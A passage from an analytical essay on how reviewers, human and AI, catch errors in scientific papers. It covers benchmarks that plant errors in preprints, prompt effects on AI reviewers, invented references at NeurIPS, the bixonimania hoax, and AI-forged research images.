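| 86% for three, zero for the other six | 33% | 33% |

In the last row, the reviewers have a complete blind spot, and the editor gains nothing by going from three reviewers to six. This problem comes from errors that everyone finds hard to find and from editors who choose reviewers with the same training and habits. Differences between reviewers don't cause it by themselves. If the editor chooses at random, some panels will include a very thorough reviewer and others won't, but the average stays the same.

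The results from the three scientists who searched 100 trial reports give some idea of how much real readers' findings overlap. Working separately, they found a total of 446 discrepancies, of which 299 were found by only one scientist, 78 by two and 69 by all three. If every discrepancy had been equally visible and the scientists equally skilled, the same number of detections would have given about 260, 155 and 30. The number found by all three was more than twice what this predicts, and the number found by exactly two was only half. So a few discrepancies were easy for all of them and many were hard, as in the table's second row. A fourth, senior scientist then found 33 that all three had missed.

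The impossible heart-failure score is a more extreme example. All 260 readers missed it. If each had independently had a 4.7 per cent chance of noticing it, the chance of them all missing it would have been about four in a million. We can therefore learn almost nothing about that particular discrepancy from the average detection rate, and adding more readers of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

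An editor who wants to catch more errors should look for reviewers who check different things. Bruce and colleagues pooled two trials at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* in which editors added a statistical reviewer to the usual ones. The addition improved the final manuscripts by 0.58 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but the trials were small and the scale measured how well the research was reported, not how many errors remained. Bruce and colleagues also examined five comparisons of reviewer training or feedback with a journal's usual process and concluded that training did not improve the quality of reviews.

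After publication, a paper reaches readers whom no editor would have thought to ask for a review. According to Times Higher Education's *Mistakes found in paper that identified retraction-error link*, an academic found three errors of rounding, labelling and graphing in the study of the 100 trial reports almost as soon as the *BMJ* had published it. The academic wondered whether somebody had planted them to test readers' attention.

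## Whether reviewers who catch obvious errors also catch subtle ones

The *BMJ* trials graded their planted errors by importance, as major or minor, rather than by difficulty, so they can't show whether a referee who catches easy errors also catches hard ones. A tester would have to give each referee many errors at several levels of difficulty, and few referees have time for that. Testing AI reviewers this way is much cheaper. Zubeldia and colleagues logged about $520 in model fees for half of their benchmark, including planting the errors, generating the reviews and marking them.

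### Twelve systems and 357 errors

The planted errors are in 15 astrophysics preprints from a single day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from a single day in July. Both days are after the models' training data ends. The errors are of four kinds (citations, numbers, mathematics and "general issues") and three levels (subtle, clear and blatant). In a subtle numerical error, for example, the abstract gives a ratio as 0.35 and the body gives it as 0.34. In a clear one, the abstract has −5.1 and the body has −1.5. In a blatant one, the abstract of a paper on 14 dwarf galaxies gives the number as 140.

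Six of the twelve systems were single calls to a language model (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro), with a short and a long prompt for each model. Two more were Claude Code, which lets Claude Opus 4.7 run code, open files and fetch papers, also with both prompts. Three were publicly available AI reviewers. The researchers built the last one, Skepthical, which has a separate module for each kind of error. They froze its settings the day before the astrophysics papers appeared, so they couldn't have tuned it to those papers, but they were still evaluating their own system on a test they had designed.

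A panel of three language models decided whether each review had identified each error. One of the researchers then made 132 of the same decisions for one paper, without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a review with identifying an error it had missed.

| System | Astrophysics errors caught | Machine-learning errors caught |
|---|---|---|
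| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 40.7% | not run |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 28.8% | 34.4% |
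| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Zubeldia and colleagues found the ranking of the systems "essentially the same at every severity level". Skepthical, Claude Code with the long prompt and GPT-5.5 with the long prompt each caught between 57 and 73 per cent of the subtle errors. The two small models that ranked lowest caught fewer than 5 per cent of even the blatant ones. One of them, OpenReviewer-8B, had been trained further on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences, but it did barely better on machine-learning papers than on astrophysics papers.

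This fits the ladder of errors, since the system missed nearly every blatant error and, as that would suggest, missed the subtle ones too.

Catching blatant errors was a poor guide to catching subtle ones. GPT-5.5 with the short prompt caught every blatant numerical error in both fields, but only 42 per cent of the subtle ones in astrophysics and 47 per cent in machine learning. On machine-learning citations, Claude Opus 4.7 with the long prompt caught 80 per cent of the blatant errors but 27 per cent of the subtle ones. Each of these rates is based on at most 15 errors. Litvak's first set of errors was too easy to rank the language models, but on the final set their scores ranged from 36 to 71 out of 100.

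### What the three levels measure

Detection rates don't always rise from one level to the next, because the three levels reflect both how large an error is and how easy it is to see. The next table gives average detection rates by kind of error for all systems except the two small models.

| Kind of error | Astrophysics: subtle | clear | blatant | Machine learning: subtle | clear | blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
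| Citations | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Numbers | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Mathematics | 47.3% | 40.4% | 59.3% | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
| General issues | 53.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

Among general issues, the systems caught more errors at the lowest level than at the middle level. The lowest level includes typos, which are easier to see than the middle level's references to evidence that isn't in the paper.

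In astrophysics, the systems caught 24 per cent of the blatant citation errors but 54 per cent of the subtle numerical ones. The researchers didn't try to match the levels across kinds of error, so these rates needn't agree. But one of the blatant citation errors turns a cited upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays into a lower limit, and it is hard to call that less serious than a slip from 0.34 to 0.35. The slip contradicts another number in the same paper, whereas a reviewer can often catch a citation error only by knowing or opening the cited work. So detection depends heavily on which check an error requires, as the third answer predicts.

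### The same ranking, but different errors

One reviewer can outperform another at every level of difficulty, and the two can still catch different errors. A consistent ranking of reviewers therefore doesn't show that errors fall on a single scale from obvious to subtle. If they do, then whenever one reviewer catches an error and misses a second, no other reviewer should catch the second and miss the first.

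Zubeldia and colleagues correlated the lists of errors that different systems caught in the astrophysics papers. A correlation of 1 means the lists were identical, and 0 means they overlapped no more than chance would produce. The correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. Skepthical and Claude Code with the long prompt had a correlation of 0.27 overall, but only about 0.04 for citations and for numbers.

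The result for numerical errors is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on very few misses. Skepthical missed nine of the 45 errors and Claude Code missed four, and the correlation of 0.04 corresponds to one shared miss. If they had shared two, it would have been 0.23. The result for citations is more reliable. Skepthical caught 21 of 45 errors and Claude Code caught 12, and the correlation implies that both caught about six of the same ones. Together they therefore caught about 27, well above what either caught alone.

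Pooling the results of many systems gives another test. If any system that caught an error also caught every easier one, the best system would catch everything the others caught, so pooling would add nothing. If the systems were independent and all errors were equally hard, pooling would catch nearly everything.

| | Best system alone | Pooled, strict ladder | Pooled, actual | Pooled, independent |
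|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 71% | 71% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* | 71.6% | 71.6% | 83.3% | 99.3% |

The last column is calculated from the individual scores of the eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard and the six language models pooled in the other benchmark. Both actual figures fall between the extremes. Some errors are hard for every system, but each system also catches some that stronger ones miss.

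Chance could produce the same pattern if a system caught an error in one run and missed it in another. Litvak ran each language model three times, and the repeats turned up no additional errors. Each model therefore seems to miss the same errors consistently, though he notes that he could have varied the settings that control randomness.

A still coarser skill is telling a weak paper from a strong one, which is closer to what a nonsense hoax tests. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* measured this by checking whether a system made more comments on papers with few citations, rejections or low review scores than on successful ones. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small, cheap model, read each paper in one go, it made more comments on the weaker paper in 80 per cent of pairs but caught only 31.0 per cent of planted errors. When the same model worked through papers one passage at a time, in a system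 called OpenAIReview, it caught more of the errors (55.8 per cent) but picked out the weaker paper less often (60 per cent of the time).

I would not lean heavily on that contrast.

The paired papers date from 2021 and 2022, so the models may have learned these papers' reputations in training. Counting comments is also a crude way to measure a verdict.

### Telling the model what to check

The two prompts in the twelve-system test come close to separating engagement from skill. The short one is a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one takes 5,946 words to explain what to check and how. Claude Code had the same model, tools and access to other papers in both runs, so only the prompt changed. On astrophysics, it caught 28.8 per cent of errors with the short prompt and 61.0 per cent with the long one.

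Records of the astrophysics runs show that the difference came from how much checking the model did. It could write and run programs under either prompt. With the short prompt, it read the paper and wrote its report, but with the long one it typically took nine steps, and over the whole set it wrote and ran 21 multi-line programs to check calculations.

Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a prompt of 471 words, which names the four kinds of error with a brief example of each and says little about how to find them. These are Claude Code's results on astrophysics with all three:

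| Kind of error | One sentence | 471 words | 5,946 words | First rate ÷ last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 42.2% | 88.9% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Mathematics | 19.0% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 0.27 |
| Citations | 8.9% | 20.0% | 26.7% | 0.33 |
| General issues | 44.4% | 33.3% | 55.6% | 0.80 |
| All | 28.8% | 53.1% | 61.0% | 0.47 |

If the longest prompt made the model perform every check without changing its skill at any of them, the last column would show the share of checks it performed under the one-sentence prompt. It would have done about half the numerical checks, a quarter of the mathematical ones and most of the general reading. A single figure for all checks would hide these differences.

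The long prompt could have taught the model better methods as well as telling it to look. For numbers and mathematics, though, the 471-word prompt did nearly as well, so telling the model to look seems to have been enough. Even with the long prompt, the model never opened a cited paper, so its engagement with citations was still far from complete.

Fewer general issues were caught with the 471-word prompt than with the single-sentence prompt. A list of things to look for may draw attention away from everything else, as with the radiologists who missed a breast tumour while marking lung nodules. But on the machine-learning papers, the longer prompt raised the detection rate for general issues from 55.6 to 62.2 per cent, so the drop may be due to chance.

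On astrophysics, the long prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 11.9 to 37.3 per cent, but GPT-5.5's only from 60.5 to 61.3. The gap between the best and worst of the three models shrank from 49 points to 24. About half of the apparent difference in ability was therefore a difference in what the models checked without being told.

The way a system takes a model through a paper also affects how many errors it catches. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, GPT-5.5 caught 59.8 per cent of planted errors when it read the paper in one go and 71.6 per cent in OpenAIReview, which checks each passage against its neighbours and a running summary. The gains were largest for errors in the prose. But coarse, a more elaborate system that divides the paper among several agents and then filters their comments, caught fewer errors than a single prompt with each of the four models that ran in both.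 The filter may throw out correct objections, much as a referee may notice an error and leave it out of the report.

### Whether the better systems just object more

Results on the clean copies suggest that the systems didn't raise their detection rates mainly by making more objections. On machine learning, the long prompt raised GPT-5.5's detection rate from 63.9 to 81.1 per cent, while its objections to the 15 clean papers fell from 131 to 69. Claude Code's false-positive rate on astrophysics fell from 7.4 to 3.5 per cent as its detection rate doubled. In Litvak's figures, GPT-5.5 also caught more errors with fewer comments when its reasoning was on (71 errors, 512 comments) than when it was off (66 errors, 704 comments).

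With the 471-word prompt, between 17 and 27 per cent of the single models' objections in astrophysics were false, compared with 3 to 6 per cent with the long prompt. Most of the additional false objections concerned mathematics. Across the stronger systems in Zubeldia and colleagues' main comparison, 30 per cent of mathematical objections were false in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning.

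These rates are less reliable than the detection rates. The judges of general issues often disagreed with one another about whether an objection was false, and no human checked their decisions. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical objections, which might favour Skepthical.

### Citations and omissions

Skepthical, which has to download and read cited papers, caught 46.7 per cent of the citation errors in astrophysics. No other system in the main comparison caught more than 26.7 per cent. In machine learning, Skepthical lost this advantage. It caught 53.3 per cent, while three systems that opened no cited papers caught between 57.8 and 60.0 per cent.

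To find the reason, Zubeldia and colleagues had Claude sort the citation errors in one pass. In machine learning, 14 of the 45 were errors that someone who knows the field could reject from memory, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper. In astrophysics only four were. If both fields had the same mix of errors, the single models with the long prompt would still have caught 39.6 per cent of them in machine learning, compared with 16.7 per cent in astrophysics. So most of the improvement came from the models knowing the machine-learning literature better, since how obvious a wrong citation is depends on what the reviewer has already read.

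Skepthical missed the remaining errors largely because it did not examine the passages containing them. It checks only a limited number of the claims that rest on citations, and its citation module most often missed an error because it had not selected the claim for checking.

Omissions give a reviewer even less evidence of an error. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system caught were deletions. In one paper, he removed the statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and the assurance that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the missing assurance. Without it, the authors might have tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked.

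Litvak compares this with AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which language models had to identify what was deleted from a document. The models did badly even when given the original.

A missing assurance may not be an error in the same sense as a wrong denominator. Plenty of honest papers lack one, and a reviewer who doesn't ask for one hasn't accepted anything false. Litvak also didn't check all 100 errors by hand. Still, other deletions were plainly serious, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main outcome. Litvak doesn't report testing a prompt that lists what a psychology paper should contain, but this would be worth trying given how much Claude Code gained from a list.

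### Why the benchmarks give such different rates

Other tests have produced much lower figures, and one found no significant effect of planted errors. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, altered the reasoning of nearly 150 papers on AI and language processing. For example, they presented correlations as causes or added a claim of a 7 per cent improvement that no experiment supported. They compared AI reviews of the original and altered versions. The altered papers should have received lower scores, fewer favourable remarks and more comments on soundness, but the reviews did not differ significantly on these measures.

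They chose this measure because a reviewer can't mention every weakness and may have good reason to put another one first. But an average over whole reviews can hide a modest number of catches. *ProReviewer* instead counted how many errors from the same benchmark the reviews identified, and found that its own system named only 27 per cent and the strongest rival 21 per cent.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and confirmed that each was detectable. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, caught 12.1 per cent of them. A one-sentence instruction to cross-check the paper raised this to 22.2 per cent for the two together and 25 per cent for Pixtral-Large.

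The models missed some kinds of error more often than others. With the ordinary prompt and no figures, Pixtral-Large caught 67 per cent of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08, and 36 per cent of the contradictory numbers. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. The models also failed at the coarser task of telling clear rejects from clear accepts, giving both nearly the same score. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway.

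| Test | Models behind the best result | What counts as a catch | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | GPT-5.5; several models in Skepthical | The review identifies the error | 81.1% (machine learning), 70.6% (astrophysics) |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5 | A comment matches the error | 71% |
| *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* | GPT-5.5 | A comment flags the altered passage | 71.6% |
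| Xi and colleagues | GPT-5 | One of ten listed passages contains the error | 39.1% |
| *ProReviewer* | a trained 8-billion-parameter model | The review identifies the error | 27% |
| Alharbi | Pixtral-Large | The review gives the error's place and nature | 25% |

Differences between models probably explain much of the spread in results. The best results in the first three tests came from GPT-5.5, and the other three tests used older or smaller models. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, changing only the model behind OpenAIReview moved the result from 33.0 to 71.6 per cent. Nobody has run one model through all six tests, so we can't say how much of the remaining spread comes from harder errors.

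Scores depend on the marking rules too. In Xi and colleagues' test, GPT-5 scored 39.1 per cent when it could list ten suspect passages but only 19.2 per cent when it could list three. Scores also depend on which errors the designers choose. Litvak kept making his errors harder until the models started to fail, so his 71 per cent isn't an estimate of how many real errors a model would catch.

*Beyond Imitation* tested its system, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, on both planted and real errors. The system caught more than 70 per cent of planted contradictions of a paper's main claim, but fewer of those that concerned minor details. On withdrawn papers whose authors had said what was wrong, it matched their explanation in 16 per cent of cases, or 26 per cent under looser marking, though it still beat the three rival systems. The drop isn't all due to the errors being real, because most of these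 papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics rather than AI, and some authors had described the error only vaguely.

The newest models in any of these tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which Litvak ran in June 2026. Later models may well do better, but not necessarily, since Opus 4.8 caught 52 of the errors in his test and the older Opus 4.6 caught 59.

### How far this carries over to human reviewers

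The order of the twelve systems was stable partly because they differ so much. Almost any test will correctly rank a reviewer who catches 70 per cent of errors above one who catches 1 per cent. Among the strongest systems, the order depended on the papers. Skepthical beat GPT-5.5 with the long prompt by nine points on astrophysics and trailed it by four on machine learning. Some human referees barely read the paper, and an easy error should expose them just as it exposed the two small models, but it would help much less in ranking conscientious referees.

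Language models also miss errors more evenly than people do. Zubeldia and colleagues found that the errors a system caught within a paper were distributed about as chance would predict, with no sign that it had read some papers and skipped others. The *BMJ*'s referees varied more than chance would explain. The two results aren't strictly parallel, because those referees were different people reading one paper, but a referee's work can also suffer in a bad week, unlike a model's.

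Unlike Greenhalgh, the AI reviewers didn't seem to stop once they had found something damning. They caught 50 per cent of errors when the worst other error in the same copy was clear and 45 per cent when it was blatant, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But every copy had four errors, so the test can't show whether a system would do better with only one to find.

The largest obstacle is that the errors that are difficult for people differ from those that are difficult for models. The 260 readers who searched a heart-failure trial for discrepancies caught 4.7 per cent of them, though many could be found by calculating a difference or a percentage. The best AI reviewers caught 80 to 91 per cent of planted numerical errors. The papers and errors were different, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a wrong sum is subtle for a person and fairly obvious for a model that can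 run code. Ranking errors by their difficulty for one may therefore be no use for the other.

Human referees could take the same test, because the lists of papers and planted errors are public. The test would need to add papers that are entirely gibberish, because even its blatant errors are single faults in otherwise sound papers. Nobody has yet compared how the same reviewer handles both kinds of paper.

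## Whether polished, AI-written papers are harder to judge

Anyone who opens a SCIgen paper can see that its sentences make no sense. Language models now write papers that make sense and have the usual headings, equations and a full list of references, but any claim, equation or reference may be wrong. Checking that the text makes sense won't expose these errors, and a reviewer may take the good writing as a reason not to check further.

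A reviewer can't check everything in a paper, so the quality of the writing affects how much they trust the parts they don't check. That was reasonable when writing fluently about a subject took some knowledge of it. Some editors still use the writing as a guide. Mohammad Hosseini, an editor of *Accountability in Research*, helped evaluate about 500 submissions in a year. He says in Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* (2026) that he and his colleagues can recognise AI-generated papers because "they can be very incoherent". But if the journal also received coherent AI-generated papers, he probably took them for human work.

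### When weak papers read as well as strong ones

As an invented example, suppose a journal receives 100 strong papers and 100 weak ones. Before language models, 80 of the strong papers and 20 of the weak ones were well written, so a well-written paper had an 80 per cent chance of being strong. The table continues the example, showing what happens once every author uses a language model, and what happens if easier writing also brings in 400 more weak papers.

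| | Well-written strong papers | Well-written weak papers | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a well-written paper is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before language models | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 4 | 80% |
| With language models | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 1.06 | 51% |
| With language models and 400 more weak papers | 95 of 100 | 450 of 500 | 1.06 | 17% |

In the second row, an editor can infer almost nothing from good writing about whether a paper is weak. Good writing is no less informative in the third row, but most well-written papers there are weak simply because most papers there are weak.

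Some authors gain from this. Fifteen of the strong papers used to read badly and now read well. Researchers who aren't native English speakers probably wrote many papers like these, and Hosseini thinks AI can particularly help them.

Reviewers who know that good writing is no longer a sign of quality can ignore it, but many may go on trusting it. Suppose a reviewer recomputes the numbers in 70 per cent of badly written papers but only 30 per cent of well-written ones, and notices a wrong denominator 60 per cent of the time when they do. The reviewer then catches the error in 42 per cent of badly written papers that contain it and 18 per cent of well-written ones. If 20 per cent of these flawed papers are well written, the reviewer catches the error in about 37 per cent of them overall. If 90 per cent are well written, that falls to about 20 per cent, even though the errors are no subtler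 and the reviewer works the same way.

### The effect of a meaningless equation

There is some experimental evidence that the look of a paper affects how people judge it. Kimmo Eriksson, who had moved from pure mathematics into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too impressed by mathematics. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to rate the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about food sharing among foragers, and the other was about the job prospects of people with criminal records. He added a sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", including an equation, to the end of one abstract, chosen at random. He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and it meant nothing in either abstract.

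On average, readers rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without it, but the effect depended on what they had studied.

| Area of degree | Readers | Average rating gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Only the last two gains are statistically significant, and 16 medical graduates are too few to show much either way. Experience didn't protect people, since the effect was at least as strong among those who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

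This supports the idea that attentive readers let nonsense through because they defer to technical language. The nonsense even raised participants' opinion of the research. But the increase was small compared with the differences between individual readers, and the task was very different from real refereeing. Most participants had a master's degree rather than a doctorate, they read only abstracts, and they earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work.

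Eriksson also cites a 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues, who added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological phenomena. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience, while neuroscientists found them no better or even worse. If the same is true of manuscripts, irrelevant technical material mainly impresses reviewers from outside the field it comes from, and an editor can reduce the problem by choosing reviewers who know that field. Eriksson didn't test whether mathematical training made the difference in his experiment, so this is only a plausible reading.

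### Restyled papers and AI reviewers

The closest recent experiment used AI reviewers instead of people. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 60 conference submissions without adding experiments, then compared the scores that AI reviewers gave the two versions. The rewritten papers scored an average of 0.45 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10 across 24 combinations of models and instructions.

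Most of the changes were stylistic. The more substantive ones were mostly new interpretations that the experiments didn't support, so a paper could become less accurate and still score higher.

The gain was modest compared with how much higher AI reviewers scored papers in general. GPT reviewers averaged 7.3 and Claude reviewers 6.1, while human reviewers averaged 4.3. Baumann and colleagues also didn't plant errors in the papers, so the result doesn't show that better style hides mistakes. An AI reviewer could list the same faults in both versions and still give the rewritten one a higher score. Human referees didn't score the rewritten papers, so we can't tell whether they would have been as easily swayed.

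Rewriting also made the papers more alike. The average similarity between their abstracts and introductions rose by 6.5 per cent. If most authors did this, style would be even less useful for telling papers apart.

### Invented references

A language model can invent a reference with a believable title and authors, and readers may not realise it is fake unless they search for it. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and checking citations, looked for such references in 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, report at least 100. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports them in 51 papers, while Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, gives at least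 53. Both counts are about 1 per cent of the papers. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding fakes, but it says its staff checked every citation its software flagged.

At least three reviewers had assessed each of these papers, and NeurIPS had told them to flag hallucinations. Some of the fake references were obvious without a search. One named its authors as John Doe and Jane Smith, and another had an identifier ending in "XXXX". The papers' polish can't explain why reviewers missed those. They probably didn't read the reference list, or read it only to see whether the paper cited the right people. But GPTZero searched only accepted papers. Reviewers may have caught many invented references in papers that NeurIPS rejected, so GPTZero's count doesn't show how often reviewers catch them.

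The NeurIPS board replied that an incorrect reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might, for example, have given a language model a partial description of a real work and asked for a formatted reference. By contrast, the Association for Computational Linguistics argues in a statement on desk-rejecting papers with invented references that a fabricated citation compromises the integrity of the entire document.

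Who is right depends partly on what the reference was supporting. Some of the references GPTZero found are to real papers with a changed title or extra authors, which is sloppy but may leave the argument intact. If the only source for a claim doesn't exist, the claim has no support. A blog post, *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), raises the question of what one invented reference implies about the quality of the rest of the paper. As The Decoder points out, GPTZero's search covered only the citations, so it can't show whether the papers with invented references have more errors in their results than the others.

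Invented references have also become more common in medicine. Among biomedical papers in the PubMed Central archive, the share with at least one invented reference rose from about 4 in 10,000 in 2023 to about 57 in 10,000 in early 2026. These figures come from a *Lancet* study by Columbia University researchers, which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes in *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026).

Made-up references may not remain a problem, since software can look up every reference before a paper goes out for review. A November headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) was "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". If that proves right, editors will lose one of the easiest ways to spot authors who haven't checked their work.

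### A disease that didn't exist

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server. She wanted to see whether chatbots would describe it as real, and several did. She had filled the studies with clues that they were fake. According to Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking*, she thanked a professor at the Starfleet Academy and listed funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. The name was also a clue, because "mania" is a psychiatric term that would not be used for a real eye condition.

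A peer-reviewed paper then cited one of the fake studies and described bixonimania as an emerging form of periorbital melanosis, a darkening of the skin around the eyes. According to AI Central's *Bixonimania*, the Springer Nature journal *Cureus* had published the paper nearly two years before retracting it on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* asked about it. The retraction notice, which Tangermann quotes in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, refers to "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease".

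The *Cureus* case differs from those in which a journal accepted nonsense, because its reviewers saw a plausible statement about a skin condition with a source attached. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* explains that the fake studies were preprints and never went through peer review. To discover the hoax, the *Cureus* reviewers had to open the source or notice that the condition's name was odd. A falsehood that was absurd in the preprint was therefore a subtle error in the paper that cited it, which fits the view that detection depends on which checks a reviewer performs.

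Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers are using AI tools to compile citations without checking them. If so, using AI contributed to the error, but the quality of the writing does little to explain why reviewers missed it.

### AI-written papers that a journal caught

The journal *IEEE Access* rejected two AI-written papers submitted as experiments, according to HeadTopics' Japanese-language summary, *AI生成論文のIEEE Access投稿失敗と科学プロセスの変革*. Language models wrote the first paper section by section, with more than 20 prompts. It looked convincing, but automated checks found invented references. A system called FARS produced the second within a day, using four AI agents to propose, plan, carry out and write up a study. The journal objected that most of the references were preprints. The figures also contained random dots and lines with meaningless labels.

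These faults were mainly in the references and figures, and fixing them wouldn't require better science. Experts who looked at the first paper made a more scientific criticism, that it treated debatable claims about physics as settled, but the summary doesn't connect this criticism with the rejection. The two cases show that a journal can catch careless AI-written papers. Testing whether its referees could find a scientific error in a careful one would require submitting a paper with real references and clean figures.

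### An editor questions the authors

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) puts less weight on novelty than on whether a paper's claims are true, and its *Acceptance Criteria* say the most important question is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports them. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, who had led the hidden-prompt test at ICML, spent two weeks as the journal's editor-in-chief on duty. He picked ten papers that were heading for rejection without review and invited their authors to talk to him.

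机器之心 reports that he discussed seven papers in meetings with their authors. He asked basic questions about the problem, the notation and the claimed results, then more technical ones. For three papers, the authors couldn't answer the basic questions. For another three, they could explain the general idea but had trouble with the details. Only one paper's author answered everything.

That paper had a major error in one of its main conclusions. Shah found the error by reading the paper, and the author admitted it. TMLR rejected all ten papers but said it would consider a corrected version of this one. So authors can understand their papers thoroughly and still be wrong, and an interview that tests their understanding won't necessarily reveal the error.

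The case also shows that an expert who reads closely can still find a serious error in a paper whose author can defend it. It is weaker evidence about polish, because we don't know how much of the paper AI wrote, and Shah chose all ten papers from submissions that had already made a poor impression. He also spent about three hours on each paper (20 to 25 hours for eight) and used a language model to help him understand them.

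Shah and three colleagues have since proposed automating the questions with a system called greCAPTCHA, which generates a supervised test from an author's own paper. They gave it to 31 researchers, who each answered questions about their own paper and an unfamiliar one. A randomly chosen score on someone's own paper would be higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar one about 90 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.90). But even at its best the system misjudged about 20 per cent of authors. It might replace good writing as a sign that the author knows the subject, but it would have passed the author whose main conclusion was wrong.

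Another option is to screen for AI-written text. For position papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026, changing one setting of the detector Pangram cut the share of papers with an AI score of at least 90 per cent from 42.7 to 12.7 per cent. Reiter (2026), in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, calls it bad practice to reject a paper based on a detector alone, and says people check all such cases by hand. Detectors also only estimate who wrote the text, and a human author can get a denominator wrong as easily as a language model can.

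### Forged images

Images provide the best evidence that a convincing appearance can fool attentive experts. *Generative AI Forgeries Fool Experts and Automated Detectors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study from the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that used 104 images of tumours and western blots (bands that show the proteins in a sample). The researchers used a generative model to alter images so that treatments appeared to have effects they didn't have, then asked 24 reviewers with doctorates to identify the manipulations.

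The reviewers were right 50.5 per cent of the time on average, about the same as guessing. The best commercial detector had an AUC of 0.790, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yesil describes all 104 images as modified, but calculating an AUC also requires genuine images, so the set presumably included both.

These reviewers knew they were looking for forgeries, so inattention is a poor explanation for their results. More time might not have helped if the images contained no visible trace of the changes. In the two-factor model, the reviewers had high engagement but almost no skill at this task. But the study tested only one generative model and two types of image, and reviewers might do better on others.

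A journal can respond by asking for the original data, as Yesil recommends. The *BMJ* found that reviewing raw data was slow and expensive, but even a careful reviewer cannot detect a forgery from the published figure if it leaves no trace there.

### Polish, volume and haste

Outside the image study, a simpler explanation for many of the misses is that reviewers have too many papers to read. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. (The Decoder calls this an increase of more than 220 per cent, but it is 128 per cent, because 21,575 is 2.28 times 9,467. The error doesn't make the article read any less smoothly.) At TMLR, submissions tripled in a year, and the share of papers that editors reject without review has risen from about 6 per cent in 2023 to about 53 per cent.

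More submissions don't always mean more work for each reviewer, though. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. But its programme committee tripled to 28,000 people, so papers per member fell by about a third. The committee may have become less experienced on average, however. Verma notes that early-career researchers do much of the reviewing. A conference that triples its committee in a year probably has to recruit many people who have seldom refereed.

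Review can also fail when a journal follows its usual procedure. nobreakthroughs' *Riding the Autism Bicycle to Retraction Town* quotes a Springer Nature statement about a paper that *Scientific Reports* was retracting over its methodology and one of its figures. Two independent reviewers had assessed the paper over two rounds and supported acceptance, so a shortage of reviewers doesn't explain the failure. They may have read it in a hurry, or read it carefully and missed the problem, but we can't tell which from the number of rounds.

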